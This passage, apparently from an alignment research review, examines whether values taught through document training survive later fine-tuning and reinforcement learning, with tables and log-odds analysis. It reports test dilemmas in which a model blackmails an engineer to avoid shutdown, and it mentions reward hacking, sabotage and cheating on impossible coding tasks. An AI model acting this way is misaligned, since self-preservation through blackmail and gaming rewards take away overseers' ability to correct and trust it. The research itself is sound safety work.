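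Baines and colleagues repeated the idea with an invented programming language, "Python 4", whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing logical operators in capitals. The documents taught eight rules, and the fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. The table shows how often models used the other four on questions that required them.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
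|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

After fine-tuning, the models used the demonstrated rules more often and the other rules less often, even though no example contradicted the latter. The largest model retained the most, but it had also been trained on more document text (about 200 million tokens, against 22 million for the smallest). These results concern coding conventions, not values, but they show that later training can weaken what documents taught without contradicting it.

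### Reinforcement learning and transplanted updates

Supervised examples show a model the right answer, while reinforcement learning rewards any method that produces it. Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason for reinforcement learning, so they didn't start from their own instruction-tuned models. They trained the base version of Gemma 4 26B on the documents and added the resulting weight change to Google's instruction-tuned version. This is the same arithmetic used to transfer a Chinese-language update to a chat model.

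With supervised task fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, the transplanted charter update worked, but more weakly than in the other models. The paper's text gives an advantage of 34 points over the control, while the full results list 40% against 20%. With reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases and no written reasoning, the advantage fell to 8 points. The models all came to choose the cheapest crew in a small majority of cases, whatever documents they had been trained on. Both rules earned the same reward in training, so the models may have settled on whichever was easier to apply without written reasoning.

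When the models could reason in writing, the transplanted update gave a moderate advantage before any reinforcement learning. That advantage shrank slightly over 256 training steps. In its reasoning, the charter model often used ideas from the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases that had appeared only in the documents, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

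The transplant complicates the comparison because the instruction-tuned model had its own preferences and the control update came from 50 million tokens instead of 190 million. In the Python 4 experiment, a transplanted model at first used almost none of the new rules. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with access to a working interpreter, it used the demonstrated rules more than 70% of the time and the undemonstrated rules about 20% of the time. So reinforcement learning doesn't always weaken the undemonstrated rules, though here their use could hardly have fallen further.

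### Persistence when later training agrees

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports a much more durable effect. The researchers tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which the model learns that an engineer will shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution that describes Claude's intended character and on stories about AI systems behaving well, then briefly fine-tuned it on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the documents did not target blackmail.

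To test whether the effect of document training lasts, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three trained first on the constitution documents, then one had ordinary fine-tuning, one trained on examples of harmless behaviour, and one trained on answers about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning in environments that reward harmlessness. The document-trained models kept their advantage, and the researchers conclude that the documents and the reinforcement learning strengthen each other's effects.

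But Kutasov and colleagues chose the environments most likely to reduce misbehaviour, and the version without documents improved too. The experiment shows that training in the same direction does not remove the documents' effect, but it doesn't test neutral or opposing training. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. Similarly, documents failed to prevent wider misbehaviour in Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking runs.

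### Loss when later training is neutral

OpenAI researchers took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained two copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, using documents about aligned AI systems for one copy and misaligned systems for the other. A third copy received neither set. All three then had supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

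On questions closely resembling the documents, the aligned-document model still did best after reinforcement learning and the misaligned-document model worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and the gap was smaller still on questions drawn from a safety textbook. In tests of deception, sabotage and cheating on impossible coding tasks, where the model acts over several steps, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

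The effect remained where the test resembled the documents. Later training may have removed a broader effect, or the documents may never have produced one at this scale. In ordinary conversation, the two document-trained models equalled or beat the model without documents on every test, and on most tests it didn't matter whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour. These results support a different explanation. The OpenAI researchers suggest that reading about alignment at all made the subject more salient to the model. That would be a disposition to notice such situations rather than to act well in them. Reinforcement learning also raised alignment scores on nearly all the conversational tests, so the three models could have started with different scores and ended with similar ones because they all improved.

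### Partial resistance when later training conflicts

Li and colleagues report that training a model on documents explaining a code of conduct greatly reduces misbehaviour in tests like Anthropic's. Baines and colleagues, who reran part of the work, give the published misbehaviour rates for Qwen2.5-32B as 68% with neither kind of training, 48% after fine-tuning on good behaviour alone, and 5% when training on the documents came before the fine-tuning.

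Baines and colleagues then replaced some of the 9,963 fine-tuning examples with answers that break the code. Replacing 2% of the examples raised misbehaviour from 6% to 31% in the model trained on the documents, and from 44% to 65% in the model trained without them. At 20%, the model with documents was back at the untreated model's rate of 67%. The related Qwen3-32B returned to its untreated rate of 51% only when 80% of the examples broke the code. These documents therefore gave real protection, which the charter documents mostly did not. The difference may arise because the remaining examples here demonstrated the code and gave reasons for following it, while those in the trading-ship task were neutral between the two rules.

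The same rerun casts some doubt on the experiment with cheese preferences. If documents shape what a model learns from later fine-tuning, the two together should change a trait T by more than the sum of their separate effects:

T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0

Baines and colleagues measured this for six base models and two values, affordability and attachment to America. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the American documents gave a value of 0.160 and the affordability documents −0.040. The American documents made three of the six models more pro-American without the cheese examples than with them, so much of the effect may come directly from the documents.

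Baines and colleagues summarise two other studies that add to the mixed picture. *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) found benefits in several settings, but they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure or conflict after supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) found that documents can shape which traits generalise from later supervised and reinforcement learning, and that the result is sensitive to the training configuration.

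### Erased, disconnected or outvoted

When a disposition stops showing in a model's behaviour, later training may have erased it, so that the model would have to learn it again from scratch. The disposition may instead still be stored but no longer affect the model's choices, or it may still affect them but be outweighed by stronger evidence.

The GLM charter model's test results don't fit erasure. Baines and colleagues quizzed it on all seven rules and asked it how it would choose a crew and how it would handle conflicts between rules and profit in other settings, such as which supplier should get an order. The model with 2% conflicting examples did about as well as the one without them. The declining Python 4 rules might have been erased, but the reported tests don't distinguish erasure from disuse.

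The published percentages allow a rough test of outvoting, using the natural logarithm of the ratio of charter choices to cheapest-crew choices. After ambiguous fine-tuning, this is ln(90/7) = 2.55 for the charter-trained GLM model and ln(37/55) = −0.40 for the control, so the documents contributed 2.95. If the conflicting examples simply add weight on the other side, they should shift both models equally and leave the contribution at 2.95. The table gives the contribution of each set of documents towards its own rule, at the largest dose for which all three models exist.

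| Model | Documents about | Ambiguous examples only | 2% opposing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | Profit | 2.52 | 2.34 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Charter | 2.95 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Profit | 1.86 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Charter | 1.41 | −0.77 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Profit | 0.77 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Charter | 1.95 | 0.13 |

The results for the profit documents in GLM-4.5-Air fit outvoting well. The model moved towards the charter but stayed almost as far from the control as before. The charter documents in the same model lost nearly two-thirds of their contribution, and in the Gemma models little or nothing remained. In those cases the later examples seem to have reduced the documents' influence, not just outweighed it. Each cell comes from one training run, and when shares are small, a slight change in them moves the figures a lot. If the control had followed the charter 7% of the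 time instead of 5%, its log-odds would shift by about 0.36.

The charter disposition in GLM-4.5-Air is best described as stored but mostly disconnected from this task. This fits the reinforcement-learning runs, where the charter model's reasoning drew on the charter but ended in a choice against it.

If the link were only inactive, a reminder should reactivate it. Baines and colleagues tested this on the charter-trained Gemma 3 27B after several kinds of task fine-tuning. Telling the model that it was an AI dispatcher made no significant difference, and neither did naming the charter and telling the model to follow it. The model followed the charter more often only when the prompt spelled out the rules. Gemma may not have learned the rules well enough to apply them without writing out its reasoning, a possibility that remains open because Baines and colleagues did not report quizzing it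 on them.

Another possibility is that the fine-tuning taught a habit confined to one kind of request. The reversed GLM model still chose rules over profit in other settings, so its broader disposition may have been intact. Jain and colleagues similarly found that their small models lost an ability under one task name but kept it under two others. Conversation alone could also hide a real change. A developer who only talked to the reversed model would see it describe the charter accurately and express approval of it, and would have no warning about its choices.

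Elasticity explains little of this. It predicts a return towards what the model would have done without the documents, but the reversed model followed the charter only 13% of the time, well below the control's 37%, so the examples taught it a new rule rather than just removing the old one. Elasticity also concerns how well a model predicts its training text, and the charter model's recall of the documents hardly changed. The content of the later examples affected the model's choices far more than the sizes of the datasets did.

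### Depth inside the model and durability

If a measurement inside the model could predict how well a disposition will last, developers could use it to test dispositions before post-training. None of the laboratory studies above looked for such a measurement. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled more of the constitution also blackmailed less, but they measured both before reinforcement learning. In the charter models, recall after fine-tuning did not reflect the change in behaviour.

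In Sam and colleagues' study, the models trained with safety data from the start had the clearest internal separation of safe from harmful text. Under the tag-based search, they were also the most robust after mathematics training. But those models were also trained on the most safety data, which could explain both results.

In their counting models, Jain and colleagues could compare internal tests for a wrapper with the number of training steps needed to restore an old ability. But the number of steps measures the durability of the original ability, not that of a disposition added later by training on documents.

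Researchers could use the charter models to test directly whether an internal measure predicts how much charter-following survives task fine-tuning. These models cover several sizes and document doses, and the last column of the table above measures what survived. Before task fine-tuning, researchers could train a probe on each model's activations to detect which crew the charter favours, then push the activations along the probe's direction and record how much the model's choice changes. If the models whose choices changed most also kept the most charter-following after the 164 conflicting examples, the internal measure would have some predictive value. Detecting the favoured crew would not be enough, because the reversed model could evidently still work with the charter's rules. Each model would need several seeds, because the surviving effects are small.
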